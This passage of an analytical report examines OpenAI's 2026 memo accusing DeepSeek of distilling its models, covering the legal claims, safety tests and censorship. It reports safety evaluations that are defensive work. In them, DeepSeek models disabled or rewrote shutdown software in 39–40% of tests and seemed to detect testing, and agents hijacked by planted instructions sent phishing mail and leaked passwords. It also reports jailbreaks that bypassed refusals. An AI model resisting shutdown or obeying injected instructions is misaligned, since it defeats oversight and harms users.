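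In July 2026 OpenAI joined Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta in signing an open letter that TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta* describes as a warning against premature restrictions on open-weight models. Forlini (2026) asks in the headline of *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* whether the companies mean it. Signing the letter is consistent with the memo if OpenAI's objection is to how DeepSeek trained its models. It is harder to reconcile with the view that free Chinese models themselves endanger American investment.

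### Revenue and the US lead

OpenAI was not yet profitable when it wrote to the committee, and its losses have remained large. The Next Web reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had third-quarter revenue of $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. Growth may have slowed since then. The Wall Street Journal reported that annualized revenue was roughly flat over the two months to the end of November, though OpenAI says it is growing rapidly.

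OpenAI's revenue nearly tripled in a year, so it is not losing its market to free alternatives. It might still earn more without them, and its large losses leave it little room to lower prices. But those losses come mainly from its decision to spend far ahead of its income. Senator Elizabeth Warren has called its partnerships "speculative" and "debt-based" and suggested that they may threaten the wider economy. An investor worried about OpenAI would have to consider that spending and competition from other American labs as well as DeepSeek.

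A lab's prices also fall quickly without any help from distillers. OpenAI told the White House in March 2025 that the cost of using a given level of AI drops about tenfold a year. Just Security reports that Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. At OpenAI's rate, the price of a given ability after seven months is

$$10^{-7/12} \approx 0.26$$

times what it was at the start. By the time a Chinese company has caught up with a model, then, that model's abilities already sell for about a quarter of their original price. The developer has to earn most of its return in the early months, when no copy exists. Distillation hurts it mainly by shortening that period. This is a rough calculation, and competition from China is presumably one of the reasons that prices fall so fast.

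Just Security argues that Chinese companies that distill American models and release the results for free are in effect subsidizing AI users around the world, while American developers bear the cost. This reasonably describes the direction of the effect, but the article doesn't estimate the revenue lost.

The last step of the argument, from lost revenue to a smaller national lead, depends on computing power. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025, in which the United States had about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China had 14%. American companies need revenue or investors' money to maintain that advantage, so a serious fall in either would matter. OpenAI's figures for 2026 don't show such a fall. The more plausible danger is that distillation could reduce the lead directly, by improving Chinese models, even if American companies went on raising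 all the money they wanted.

### The charge of hypocrisy

OpenAI trained its own models on other people's writing, much of it without permission, and critics pointed this out as soon as the company complained about DeepSeek. OpenAI defends the practice as fair use, a doctrine in US copyright law that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Computer Weekly counts 12 copyright cases against the company in New York. Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a class action over more than seven million pirated books. Computer Weekly asked OpenAI, Anthropic and Google how the Chinese companies' conduct differed from their own, and none had replied by publication.

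Musk made the point more bluntly in February, calling Anthropic "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale". He competes with Anthropic, and his later testimony about xAI weakens his standing to accuse others. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes a related objection from Tian Feng, who used to run a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. He called Anthropic's accusation against Alibaba an attempt to "kick away the ladder", meaning that the leaders want to deny others the methods they used to get ahead.

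Just Security replies that the two kinds of taking are not equivalent. The Chinese campaigns used tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts to get around access restrictions, and the companies behind them operate in a rival state with links between commercial AI and the military. People whose copyright an American lab infringes can sue it in American courts. The article also says the government has its own security interest in stopping distillation, whatever the labs have done. That last argument is sound, but it defends government action rather than OpenAI.

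The comparison is imperfect because DeepSeek's engineers would have had to accept OpenAI's terms to open an account, while a program that reads a public web page usually accepts nothing explicitly. Still, Just Security concedes that American labs may often have violated the terms of the sites they scraped. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, three authors sued OpenAI and Microsoft in June 2025 for copyright infringement, breach of contract, unjust enrichment and violations of computer-access law. OpenAI might bring several of these claims against DeepSeek.

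A clearer difference is that DeepSeek's employees would have had to hide where they were, because OpenAI blocks users in mainland China. Many websites post a file called robots.txt, which asks automated programs to leave certain pages alone but doesn't stop them from reading those pages. *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling* (Sookman, 2025) reports that a federal judge in New York ruled in December 2025 that ignoring such a file does not violate the law against circumventing copyright protections. The ruling settles only that legal claim. It doesn't make it fair to ignore a publisher's wishes, and downloading pirated books is hardly more respectable than using a router to hide one's location.

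The labs also say that their models don't replace the works they learned from, while a distilled chatbot competes directly with the model it was distilled from. Anthropic told the US Copyright Office in 2023 that training on copyrighted works "does not prevent the sale of the original works". If that is true, a lab can defend its own training and object to DeepSeek's without contradicting itself. But a reader who gets the substance of a news article from ChatGPT may never visit the newspaper's site, and publishers can fairly say that this is competition too. The labs' distinction therefore depends on facts that the courts are still deciding.

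Authors have a stronger ownership claim than OpenAI, because a novelist owns the copyright in a novel, while OpenAI signs over its rights in a model's answers to the customer. Lack of consent doesn't distinguish OpenAI's complaint, because the novelist didn't agree to the use either. The hypocrisy charge is therefore largely fair as a criticism of OpenAI's attitude to other people's work. It doesn't rebut the memo, because the company's conduct has no bearing on whether DeepSeek's employees evaded OpenAI's restrictions.

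### Is distillation illegal?

American officials and companies often describe distillation as theft of intellectual property. Google called it "effectively" a form of IP theft in its February report, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned in July that open source was "not open season on American IP". Sokhansanj, in an article Lawfare first published, finds that no kind of intellectual property fits the charge well.

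**Copyright** protects a model's software code, but a distiller never sees the code. The model's answers are a poor basis for a claim because US law does not treat an AI system as an author. It protects AI-generated text only where a person contributed enough of it, and that person would usually be the customer. Sokhansanj also thinks giving labs copyright in answers would be bad policy, since they could then control the use of text they did not write.

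Patents cover inventions, such as a particular way of training a model. A distiller can train a model on the teacher model's outputs without using any patented method. The frontier labs haven't claimed that distillation infringes their patents.

**Trade secret law** is a closer fit. It protects secrets that their owners make reasonable efforts to keep, and labs do keep their methods and training data secret. But labs sell their models' ordinary answers to anyone with an account, so those answers are hardly secret. Toner told the Senate that distillation could "potentially" count as improper acquisition of trade secrets if a developer used it to recreate a competitor's training data.

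The nearest precedent is *Compulife Software v. Newman*, a case about life insurance quotes. Anyone could get a quote from Compulife's website, but the defendants allegedly used a program to collect so many that they obtained a valuable part of the database behind it. A federal appeals court let the trade-secret claim proceed. OpenAI could similarly argue that although each answer is public, millions of them reveal something that isn't. Sokhansanj doubts that this would work, because *Compulife* involved a proprietary database and alleged copying of software code. A language model has no stored table of answers for a distiller to copy.

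Sokhansanj acknowledged that the case would be different if distillers obtained full hidden reasoning, but wrote in July 2026 that there was no evidence of this. Anthropic offered some evidence two months later, when it alleged that DeepSeek had tricked Claude into revealing normally hidden reasoning. If a court accepted that account, Anthropic would have a much better trade-secret claim than a lab whose customers had only saved ordinary answers. OpenAI's position is less certain, because in 2025 it did not say publicly whether the "reasoning outputs" that DeepSeek allegedly extracted included its models' full chains of thought.

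OpenAI's most obvious legal claim is breach of contract, since its terms forbid using its outputs to develop competing models. But Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, called the terms "likely unenforceable" in Business Insider's *OpenAI Has Little Legal Recourse Against DeepSeek, Tech Law Experts Say* (2025). He argued that DeepSeek took nothing OpenAI held copyright in, and that courts generally won't enforce a promise not to compete unless an intellectual property right supports it.

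Companies do sue over similar promises. Fastcase, which supplies legal data, sued the AI company Alexi for breach of contract and misuse of trade secrets after Alexi used Fastcase's data for an AI product. According to Proskauer, Alexi replied that the license was never meant to prohibit this use. But Alexi was a known customer that had licensed the data directly from Fastcase. If DeepSeek bought its access from a reseller, it may never have agreed to OpenAI's terms, and OpenAI would have to argue that DeepSeek knowingly helped the reseller break them.

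Sokhansanj considers computer-access law the most promising route. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it an offense to access a computer without authorization or to exceed authorized access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that a police officer who searched a license-plate database for money had not violated the Act, because he was entitled to use the database, even though his purpose was improper. By the same reasoning, a customer with a valid OpenAI account doesn't violate the Act just by training a rival model on the answers they receive.

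Getting around a block is different. In *United States v. Cuomo*, an appeals court upheld the convictions of people who used other people's credentials to extract protected records from a state website. A distiller using stolen API keys would be in a similar position. Someone who opens a new account under a false name after a ban, or uses a router to hide that they are in China, is less like the people convicted in that case, though Sokhansanj thinks such conduct could also qualify. CNAS adds that using fraudulent credentials may be wire fraud.

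OpenAI's claim that DeepSeek's employees wrote code to collect outputs is the better evidence of distillation, but collecting outputs with code is mostly a breach of contract. The claim about disguised routers is weak evidence of what they took, but it is the one that might describe a crime. Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told Congress in May 2025 that it should create new tools to "criminalize intentional distillation that violates terms of service", which suggests that existing law does not clearly do so.

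OpenAI does not appear to have sued DeepSeek. Microsoft showed that such a suit is possible, at least against resellers, when it sued the operators of a service in December 2024. The service used stolen Microsoft credentials to sell access to OpenAI's models, and customers used it to make fake sexual images. The named defendants were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom, and CNAS cites the case as an example of how hard it is to enforce American law against these networks.

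If OpenAI sued DeepSeek, which is based in Hangzhou, and won, it might still struggle to collect damages because DeepSeek has few assets in the United States. OpenAI would also have to show how it connected the accounts to DeepSeek's employees, which it has so far avoided doing in public. And its lawyers would have to argue against unauthorized training while defending the practice in another court.

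## The claims about missing safeguards and censorship

OpenAI made two more charges in the memo about how DeepSeek's models behave, the first concerning safety. According to Bloomberg's report in the Taipei Times, OpenAI said safeguards often disappear when a developer copies capabilities through distillation, which makes it easier to misuse AI in biology and chemistry. It told the committee that DeepSeek's models lacked guardrails in such areas. It also wrote, in a passage Reuters quoted and The News reprinted, that Chinese models in general were "cutting corners" on safety.

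The second charge was that DeepSeek's chatbot censors topics such as Taiwan and the Tiananmen Square massacre, and that this censorship had become more severe in recent releases. The two charges need separate evidence because a model could refuse to discuss Tiananmen but still help someone make a nerve agent, or the reverse.

Anthropic had already raised the biology problem with the US government in 2025. According to The Decoder, the company warned that R1 would give information about biological weapons even to users who expressed harmful intent, though it did not consider this an immediate threat. In its own submission, OpenAI focused on political and economic dangers and called DeepSeek "simultaneously state-subsidized, state-controlled, and freely available".

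### Why a student model may not learn to refuse

A lab usually protects a model by training it to refuse dangerous requests and by running separate filters that check prompts and answers. A developer who collects the model's answers to train a student model does not get the filters, because they are outside the model. The refusals can transfer to the student model, but only if the developer's training examples include them.

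The loss that a distilled model trains on is an average over examples, so it splits into two parts:

$$L = (1-\rho)\,L_{\text{answers}} + \rho\,L_{\text{refusals}}$$

Here $\rho$ is the share of examples in which the teacher refuses. If a developer collects a million replies and 0.5% of them are refusals, the student trains on 5,000 refusals. If the developer deletes those, $\rho$ is zero and nothing in the training rewards the student for refusing.

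Developers have good reason to delete refusals, which don't help a student model learn mathematics or coding. They also have reason to avoid asking the teacher model dangerous questions, since these could draw its owner's attention. The distillation data may therefore contain almost no refusals, even if the teacher often refuses such questions.

In Hinton and colleagues' experiment, the student model learned to recognize 3s without seeing any, so a student might also pick up some of its teacher's caution from examples on other subjects. But the student in the experiment had the teacher's full probabilities, while a developer using an API normally gets only text.

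OpenAI correctly explains why distillation doesn't automatically transfer a teacher model's safeguards along with its abilities, but the developer can still add safeguards to the new model. American labs have to do this too, because a model that has just finished pre-training has not yet learned to refuse dangerous requests.

In an April 2026 White House memo quoted by ASIS International, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that distillation campaigns allow foreign actors to "deliberately strip security protocols". He was describing deliberate removal, whereas OpenAI, as Bloomberg reported it, described safeguards getting lost. "Strip" is a poor description of distillation, since a student model never had the teacher's safeguards. The word better describes retraining a downloaded open-weight model to stop refusing requests.

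### Tests of DeepSeek's safeguards

The best public evidence available when OpenAI wrote its memo came from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique to get around the models' refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528 (the May 2025 update of R1), responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

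CAISI also tested the models as agents, planting malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. Agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than those based on leading American models. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' passwords.

These results support OpenAI's charge, but the comparison probably favored the American models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran the models from downloaded weights rather than through the developers' APIs. That can be true only of the open-weight models, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not release the weights of GPT-5 or Opus 4. CAISI presumably used those two through their owners' services, where extra filters may have blocked some requests. The comparison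 is still fair for anyone choosing between the products as provided, but it is weaker evidence of which company trained its model more carefully.

CAISI evaluated DeepSeek again in April 2026, but NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* covers only capability and cost. CAISI judged V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the American frontier overall, but the gap in natural science was small. V4 Pro scored 90% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, against 96% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On FrontierScience, a test of expert-level scientific reasoning, the scores were 74% and 79%. Any weakness in V4 Pro's safeguards would matter more because of its ability in chemistry and biology.

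In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found that V4 Pro refused every direct harmful request they sent through DeepSeek's API, but that simple attacks got past its safeguards 98% to 100% of the time. DeepSeek had evidently trained the model to refuse, so V4 Pro did have safeguards, but they would have stopped only casual users.

The fullest test of biological and chemical risks came in November. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) evaluates a later version of V4 Pro for these risks, as well as cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek commissioned the study, which is a reason for caution, but the two sides agreed on the fee in advance, and Concordia AI says DeepSeek had no chance to review or veto the findings.

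The new version was substantially safer than its predecessor, but Concordia AI found it could still help with some risky laboratory work, such as troubleshooting experiments and interpreting DNA and protein sequences. It exceeded human baselines on selected biology tests. In chemistry it was knowledgeable but not the strongest model tested. Concordia AI then attacked the model's safeguards with jailbreaks that it adjusted as it went, and safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Adding guardrails around the model improved its resistance by 18 to 47 points, with the largest gain in biology.

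V4.1 Flash-1017, from October 2026, appears to be the newest DeepSeek model that outsiders have tested for safety. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) describes 34 evaluations by Fangcun AI, a Beijing group that took no money from DeepSeek. Fangcun distinguished what the model could do from what its instructions led it to do better than most testers have. When warned of an imminent shutdown, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. The rate fell to 2% when Fangcun explicitly told it to allow the shutdown.

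Fangcun found the new model safer than earlier V4 models in several respects, but it tested how the models behave as agents, so its results don't settle OpenAI's charge about biology and chemistry. The new model also often appeared to detect that it was being tested, so it may behave differently in ordinary use. Concordia AI reported the same problem with some of its tests.

### Distillation, choices or open weights

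Weak safeguards in a DeepSeek model could result from distillation, from DeepSeek's own priorities, or from the release of weights that anyone can alter. The evidence mostly supports the last two explanations.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a paper introducing a family of open models, includes a comparison of four open-weight models as agents. The researchers gave each model the same 194 malicious requests and recorded how often it refused completely. They also graded the severity of what it did, which shows how often it gave help that someone could act on:

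| Model | Refused completely | Gave actionable help |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 71.6% | 22.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 69.6% | 25.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58.8% | 34.5% |
| K2-Horizon | 58.2% | 34.0% |

According to Anthropic's February figures, Kimi K3's developer, Moonshot, allegedly had more than 20 times as many exchanges with Claude as DeepSeek did. If distillation were the main cause of weak safeguards, one might expect Kimi to refuse less often than DeepSeek's model, but it refused more often. Two companies are too few to establish a pattern, and neither model did well. NIST reports that in British and American government tests, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. This gives some support to OpenAI's remark about Chinese developers in general.

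The change in V4 Pro is better evidence that DeepSeek's choices matter. If the numbers in the version names are dates, the safer version came out in August, weeks after the July campaign in which DeepSeek allegedly collected over 12 million exchanges with Claude. If both accounts are right, DeepSeek made its model safer during a period of heavy distillation. DeepSeek also trains its models to decline political questions, so it knows how to teach a model to refuse. It can largely decide how much effort to put into training its models to refuse questions about pathogens.

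Open weights limit what that effort can achieve. DeepSeek can put filters around the model on its own website, but a company that downloads the weights gets the model without them. Concordia AI found that V4 Pro rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being turned off in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails, compared with 12% with guardrails. Users who download the weights can also retrain the model to remove its refusals, and DeepSeek can't recall copies people have already downloaded.

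However, openness may not explain all of the gap CAISI found in 2025. One of the American models it tested, OpenAI's gpt-oss, is also open-weight. If gpt-oss was among the models behind the 8% figure, an open-weight model can resist common jailbreaks much better than DeepSeek's did. NIST's summary does not give gpt-oss a separate score.

A stronger version of OpenAI's argument is that distillation may give a developer dangerous abilities sooner than it could have built them itself, and before it has done the corresponding safety work. Distillation could then increase the risk without weakening any safeguard. But the argument depends on how much ability DeepSeek gained from American models, which nobody outside the company has been able to measure. It would apply most strongly to biology and chemistry, but only if DeepSeek gained ability in those fields. In February, Anthropic described DeepSeek's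 targets as reasoning, grading and politically sensitive questions.

### DeepSeek's safety policy

On 3 December 2026, ten months after the memo, DeepSeek published a summary of its policy for managing serious risks. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) lists the areas it covers: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. DeepSeek will place each new model in one of three tiers, separately for each area:

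| Tier | The model's ability in that area | Condition for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the usual safety assessments |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Further risk analysis, mitigation and approval |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | Documented evidence of a sufficient margin below DeepSeek's red lines |

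If DeepSeek plans to release a model openly, it says it will test the model without the filters it uses on its own services. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, says the reason is that those filters are not released with the weights. Releases in the upper two tiers need approval from an internal ethics committee of at least seven people from management and teams including safety, law and product development. DeepSeek may also invite outside experts. Liu says it remains to be seen whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with profit.

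The tiers measure a model against its competitors, so a DeepSeek model could drop from L2 to L1 without becoming any safer if another company releases a more dangerous open-weight model. DeepSeek could reply that its release would then add little to what people can already download. That is reasonable for a single release, but if several companies followed the same rule, they could loosen each other's requirements over time.

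The policy might not have changed much for DeepSeek's recent models. Concordia AI found V4 Pro 0813 to be below the strongest open-weight models in every area it tested, so the model would probably have qualified for L1. Still, DeepSeek has now publicly committed to withholding weights in some circumstances, and it has paid for an outside evaluation whose results were partly unflattering. Both make the charge of cutting corners less convincing than it was in February.

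### Censorship in the app and in the model

The House Select Committee on the CCP had already accused DeepSeek in April 2025 of relying on a model that "covertly censors and manipulates information pursuant to Chinese law". A user may encounter this censorship in three forms, which come from different parts of the product.

The most visible form of censorship is a filter in DeepSeek's online service. Software outside the model can block a question, cut off an answer or interfere with a web search. Sometimes the user's computer receives nearly all of an answer, but the web page doesn't display it. Someone who downloads the weights and runs the model elsewhere avoids this filter.

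A refusal trained into the model comes with the weights. According to CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia, the study R1dacted still found censorship when R1 ran on the researchers' own machines. The filters in DeepSeek's app could not have caused it, because the researchers were not using the app.

The third form is slant, in which the model answers fluently but follows the official line. China Media Project (2025) calls this "guidance", after the Communist Party's term for shaping public opinion. For example, when asked about natural disasters in China, R1 treated government figures as infallible and presented the leadership's response as effective and humane. It left out dissenting voices or dismissed them as biased. Another study reviewed by CEIAS found Party slogans even in R1's answers about culture and tourism. Slant is harder for users to notice than a refusal because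 the answer looks complete.

CAISI's 2025 evaluation, which also covered security, found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Party narratives as the American models did. In a later evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI used a larger set of questions and measured the average percentage of Party talking points that each model's answers agreed with. Kimi scored about 26% in Chinese, roughly the same as DeepSeek's R1-0528. It scored 7% in English, so testing a model only in English can miss most of its slant.

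### Did the censorship get worse?

Some evidence from 2025 supports OpenAI's claim that recent releases were more heavily censored. The pseudonymous developer of SpeechMap, a site that compares how models handle controversial subjects, called R1-0528 "the most censored DeepSeek model yet for criticism of the Chinese government", according to *DeepSeek’s updated R1 AI model is more censored, test finds*. China Media Project found that stock official answers became more common from one DeepSeek release to the next. It concluded that the company was moving toward greater political control even as its models became more competitive.

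The two tests support the claim that censorship increased during the first half of 2025, and their agreement adds some confidence because they used different methods. But both appeared within a few weeks of R1-0528's release in May 2025, more than eight months before the memo, so they are weaker evidence about whatever OpenAI considered recent in February 2026. CAISI's test of V4 Pro did not provide newer evidence on censorship.

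### What censorship implies about distillation

A model trained on ChatGPT's ordinary answers about Tiananmen would give similar answers about the massacre. DeepSeek's censorship must therefore come mainly from another source, and it is no evidence that DeepSeek distilled American models. It is hardly evidence against distillation either, because a developer can collect millions of answers about mathematics and code without asking about Taiwan.

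DeepSeek allegedly asked Claude for acceptable versions of politically sensitive questions, and could have used the replies to train a model to steer conversations away from forbidden subjects. If so, an American model's output contributed to the censorship, but only because DeepSeek asked for suitable examples.

Political traits transfer unevenly to the models that Western developers have built from DeepSeek's. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, describes a DeepSeek model that claimed there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs. A student model distilled from it said that evidence showed the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". But China Media Project found that Bespoke-Stratos, one of the models Western companies claimed to have rehabilitated, still followed the official framing on Taiwan. Sweden's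 Psychological Defence Agency, in *Guided Intelligence*, also found that developers building on Chinese models struggled to remove the slant.

These results are compatible, since the outcome depends on the model a developer starts with and the examples it uses. They also matter for the claim about missing safeguards, because if a student model can lose its teacher's political line, it can lose its teacher's safeguards on weapons in the same way.

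American models also have political weaknesses. Fortune (2026) reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favorable to Beijing in Chinese than in English. A study in *Nature* found that text from Chinese state media gets into AI training data and can influence how models answer questions about China. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, found that models from four American companies, including OpenAI, refused requests to criticize governments that restrict political speech more than twice as often as requests to criticize governments that don't.

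Some of DeepSeek's slant may therefore come from the Chinese text available online, without anyone at the company intending it. But the text can't explain the filters in DeepSeek's app, and it is unlikely to explain why DeepSeek's models repeated so many more Party narratives than the American models did in CAISI's test.

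## What OpenAI asked for and how lawmakers responded

OpenAI also used the memo to ask for help, telling the Select Committee that one company's defenses would not stop distillation because adversaries would turn to the provider with the weakest protection. It proposed an "ecosystem security" approach covering all the companies through which people reach American models. It wanted labs and the government to share intelligence and best practices. It also wanted to close the loopholes that API routers create and limit adversaries' access to American computing power, cloud services and payment services.

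The reasoning is sound, if limited, because a distiller needs only one good teacher model. If OpenAI blocked DeepSeek completely and another lab did not, DeepSeek could train on answers from the other lab's model, and OpenAI would still face a stronger competitor. DeepSeek's alleged use of Claude in July 2026 is consistent with this, although nobody has shown that it chose Claude because OpenAI's models had become harder to access.

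But rules about accounts or routers would not protect a model that its developer gives away. Anyone can download OpenAI's own gpt-oss and collect as many answers as their chips can produce. Common standards would also cost some companies more than others. OpenAI already runs classifiers, employs reviewers and bans accounts, so a standard set at its level would cost it little, but a small company that resells access to models might struggle to meet it.

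The obvious way to close the router loophole is to require router companies to identify their customers, as banks do, and to answer labs' questions about suspicious traffic. Such a rule would not cover developers who run routing software themselves. It would also make it somewhat harder to use services that let programmers switch from OpenAI to a cheaper rival, so OpenAI could gain commercially even if the rule caught no distillers.

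Limits on payments might work better than bans on accounts. A reseller can replace accounts cheaply, but it still has to pay the labs, and shared payment methods helped link DeepSeek's alleged Claude accounts to one another. A card company that cut off a reseller could disable many accounts at once. The labs can already refuse cards they recognize, so the government would help mainly by finding out who is behind the cards. Neither step would do much about customers who use stolen API keys.

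### Electricity and chips

The memo's passages on electricity and chip exports are part of a case OpenAI had been making in Washington for some time, and have little to do with whether DeepSeek's employees evaded OpenAI's restrictions. In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) told the White House that national security gave the country a chance to modernize its economy, update its energy grid and create well-paid jobs.

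OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Christopher Lehane, asked the White House to close what he called the "electron gap" by building 100 gigawatts of new energy capacity a year, according to Utility Dive. He wrote that China had added 429 gigawatts in the previous year, more than a third of the entire US grid. By those figures, OpenAI's request would expand the US grid by roughly 8% a year, and China would still add about four times as much capacity at the previous year's pace.

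OpenAI would be one of the main beneficiaries because it is building data centers that need a great deal of power. More generating capacity would help the company whether or not DeepSeek had distilled its models, so the distillation allegation does not strengthen the case for the request. The request may still be good policy, since other industries and households would also benefit.

Limits on chip exports would also help OpenAI, because its Chinese competitors would have fewer chips and American buyers would have less competition for Nvidia's output. However, the fewer chips a Chinese developer has, the more it gains by training on an American model's outputs. Tighter export controls could therefore increase the distillation OpenAI complained about, unless American labs also improved their defenses.

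OpenAI returned to the wider argument in May 2026, in a letter to the party leaders in both chambers about what it called "strategic compute". It described frontier AI systems as strategic assets and warned that the American lead could not be taken for granted.

### Moolenaar's reply

John Moolenaar, the committee's chairman, responded the same day. "This is part of the CCP's playbook: steal, copy, and kill," he said in a statement that Bloomberg quoted and the Taipei Times carried. He predicted that Chinese companies would keep distilling American models, "just like when they ripped off OpenAI to build DeepSeek".

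Moolenaar was more certain than OpenAI that DeepSeek had built its models by distillation. He treated the question as settled, and his committee had more or less reached that conclusion in April 2025. He also blamed the Communist Party, though OpenAI's claims about routers and code referred to DeepSeek employees.

The immediate congressional response was one statement, from a member who already held the view OpenAI was putting forward. No reaction to the memo is on record from Ro Khanna, the committee's senior Democrat, from its other members or from any senator. Democrats may still have agreed with the memo, since both parties had supported the committee's 2025 report.

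Two weeks earlier, Moolenaar had given a different account of DeepSeek's success. In a 29 January letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, he wrote that Nvidia's records showed how its support had allowed DeepSeek to "dramatically improve" R1. The House Select Committee on the CCP said Nvidia had told it that the company worked with DeepSeek to promote the AI "ecosystem" and improve Nvidia's own products.

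DeepSeek could have both collected answers from ChatGPT and had excellent engineering help from Nvidia. But the more R1 owed to Nvidia's help, the less reason there is to credit distillation for its quality. The two explanations also call for different responses, because export controls could address Nvidia's help but not disguised access to ChatGPT.

In the same letter, the House Select Committee on the CCP cited a test by the security firm CrowdStrike in which R1 wrote substantially more vulnerable code when a prompt connected the user with Uyghurs or the Falun Gong. CrowdStrike could not determine why. The committee was already targeting DeepSeek for several reasons, including distillation, when OpenAI sent its memo.

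The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD) explicitly responded to OpenAI's allegations a day after the memo, urging Washington to strengthen NIST, the government's standards agency. FDD described the agency as understaffed and dependent on unstable funding. The proposal was modest and practical, since writing standards against distillation requires staff.

### Sharing information between labs

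The labs could act on one of OpenAI's requests, to share information about distillation, without waiting for Congress. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete for customers, but they have shared such information through the Frontier Model Forum, to which all three belong. This shows that OpenAI followed its own advice, but not that the memo persuaded anyone else.

Sharing can make detection much more accurate, depending on how the labs use what they learn. Suppose again that 100 of a million customers are distilling, and that a lab's classifier catches 90% of distillers but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Now suppose that all the customers use two labs, and that the two classifiers make their mistakes independently:

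| Policy | Distillers blocked | Legitimate users blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One lab blocks everyone it flags | 90 | about 10,000 |
| Both labs block anyone that either flags | 99 | about 19,900 |
| Both labs block only users that both flag | 81 | about 100 |

If the labs exchange blacklists, they catch a few more distillers and block twice as many innocent customers. If they instead use each other's findings to confirm their own, almost half of the people they block are distillers, up from fewer than one in a hundred.

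Real results would be worse than this. The two labs' mistakes would not be independent, because a company that sends thousands of automated math problems for an honest reason would look suspicious to both. A rule that requires two flags would also miss a distiller that used only one lab. Even so, the example suggests that sharing evidence is more useful than sharing lists of names.

Antitrust law is another reason for caution, because competitors that agree on which customers to refuse risk being accused of organizing a boycott. A reseller that also competes with them on price could plausibly make that accusation. Labs can reduce that risk by exchanging evidence but deciding separately whom to ban. In 2015, Congress exempted companies from antitrust law for sharing certain information about cyber threats, but it is unclear whether a pattern of prompts would qualify.

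Privacy limits what the labs can exchange. Prompts can contain medical details or a company's unreleased code, and cloud providers have promised some customers not to pass them on. A lab can partly avoid this problem by sharing payment details or the template behind a batch of prompts instead of the conversations. That works well for crude campaigns, but less well when a reseller mixes one customer's distillation with thousands of other people's ordinary requests.

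### The April hearings

The Select Committee held a hearing on the subject on 16 April 2026. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute cited OpenAI's memo in his written testimony. He also told the committee that all the major American AI companies, including xAI, had accused Chinese companies of distillation attacks.

Mahmood called R1 the product of "the first highly publicized distillation attack". He cited a paper in which DeepSeek described using external data to improve the model. But external data can come from many places, including web pages, so the paper is weak evidence of an attack on OpenAI.

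Coalition for Prosperous America's *In Hearing, Congress Says China Stealing American AI Models* describes committee leaders as convinced of the theft and witnesses as more concerned about chips. One witness called supplying China with advanced chips "the modern equivalent of selling rockets to the Soviets during the moon race". The Coalition lobbies for American producers and may have chosen testimony that suited it.

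He supported the AI Overwatch Act, which would require the government to notify Congress before approving such exports, along with assurances that they don't come at the expense of domestic demand. OpenAI, as one of the largest users of these chips, would benefit directly from those assurances. He also recommended the MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill that would ultimately need support from the European Union, Japan and South Korea to work. As the Coalition describes them, neither bill would stop anyone from sending prompts to ChatGPT.

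The committee also published its report *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must* in April. It drew on the memo to describe the methods and on evidence from Anthropic and Google to show the scale.

On 22 April Helen Toner testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee. She cited OpenAI's letter in a footnote, along with the reports from Google and Anthropic. She told senators that AI companies have to balance preventing misuse against giving people easy access to their products. For example, a lab that asked every new customer for a passport would stop some distillers but also lose programmers who wanted to try the model briefly.

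Toner's warning against attributing Chinese progress to theft alone also applies to remedies. If Congress believed that DeepSeek depended on ChatGPT, it might expect better defenses against distillation to decide the competition, and neglect chips, research and skilled immigration. The Select Committee's witnesses had made a similar point about chips six days earlier. The memo entered the record of both chambers, but not all the witnesses who discussed it thought distillation should be the priority.

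### H.R. 8283

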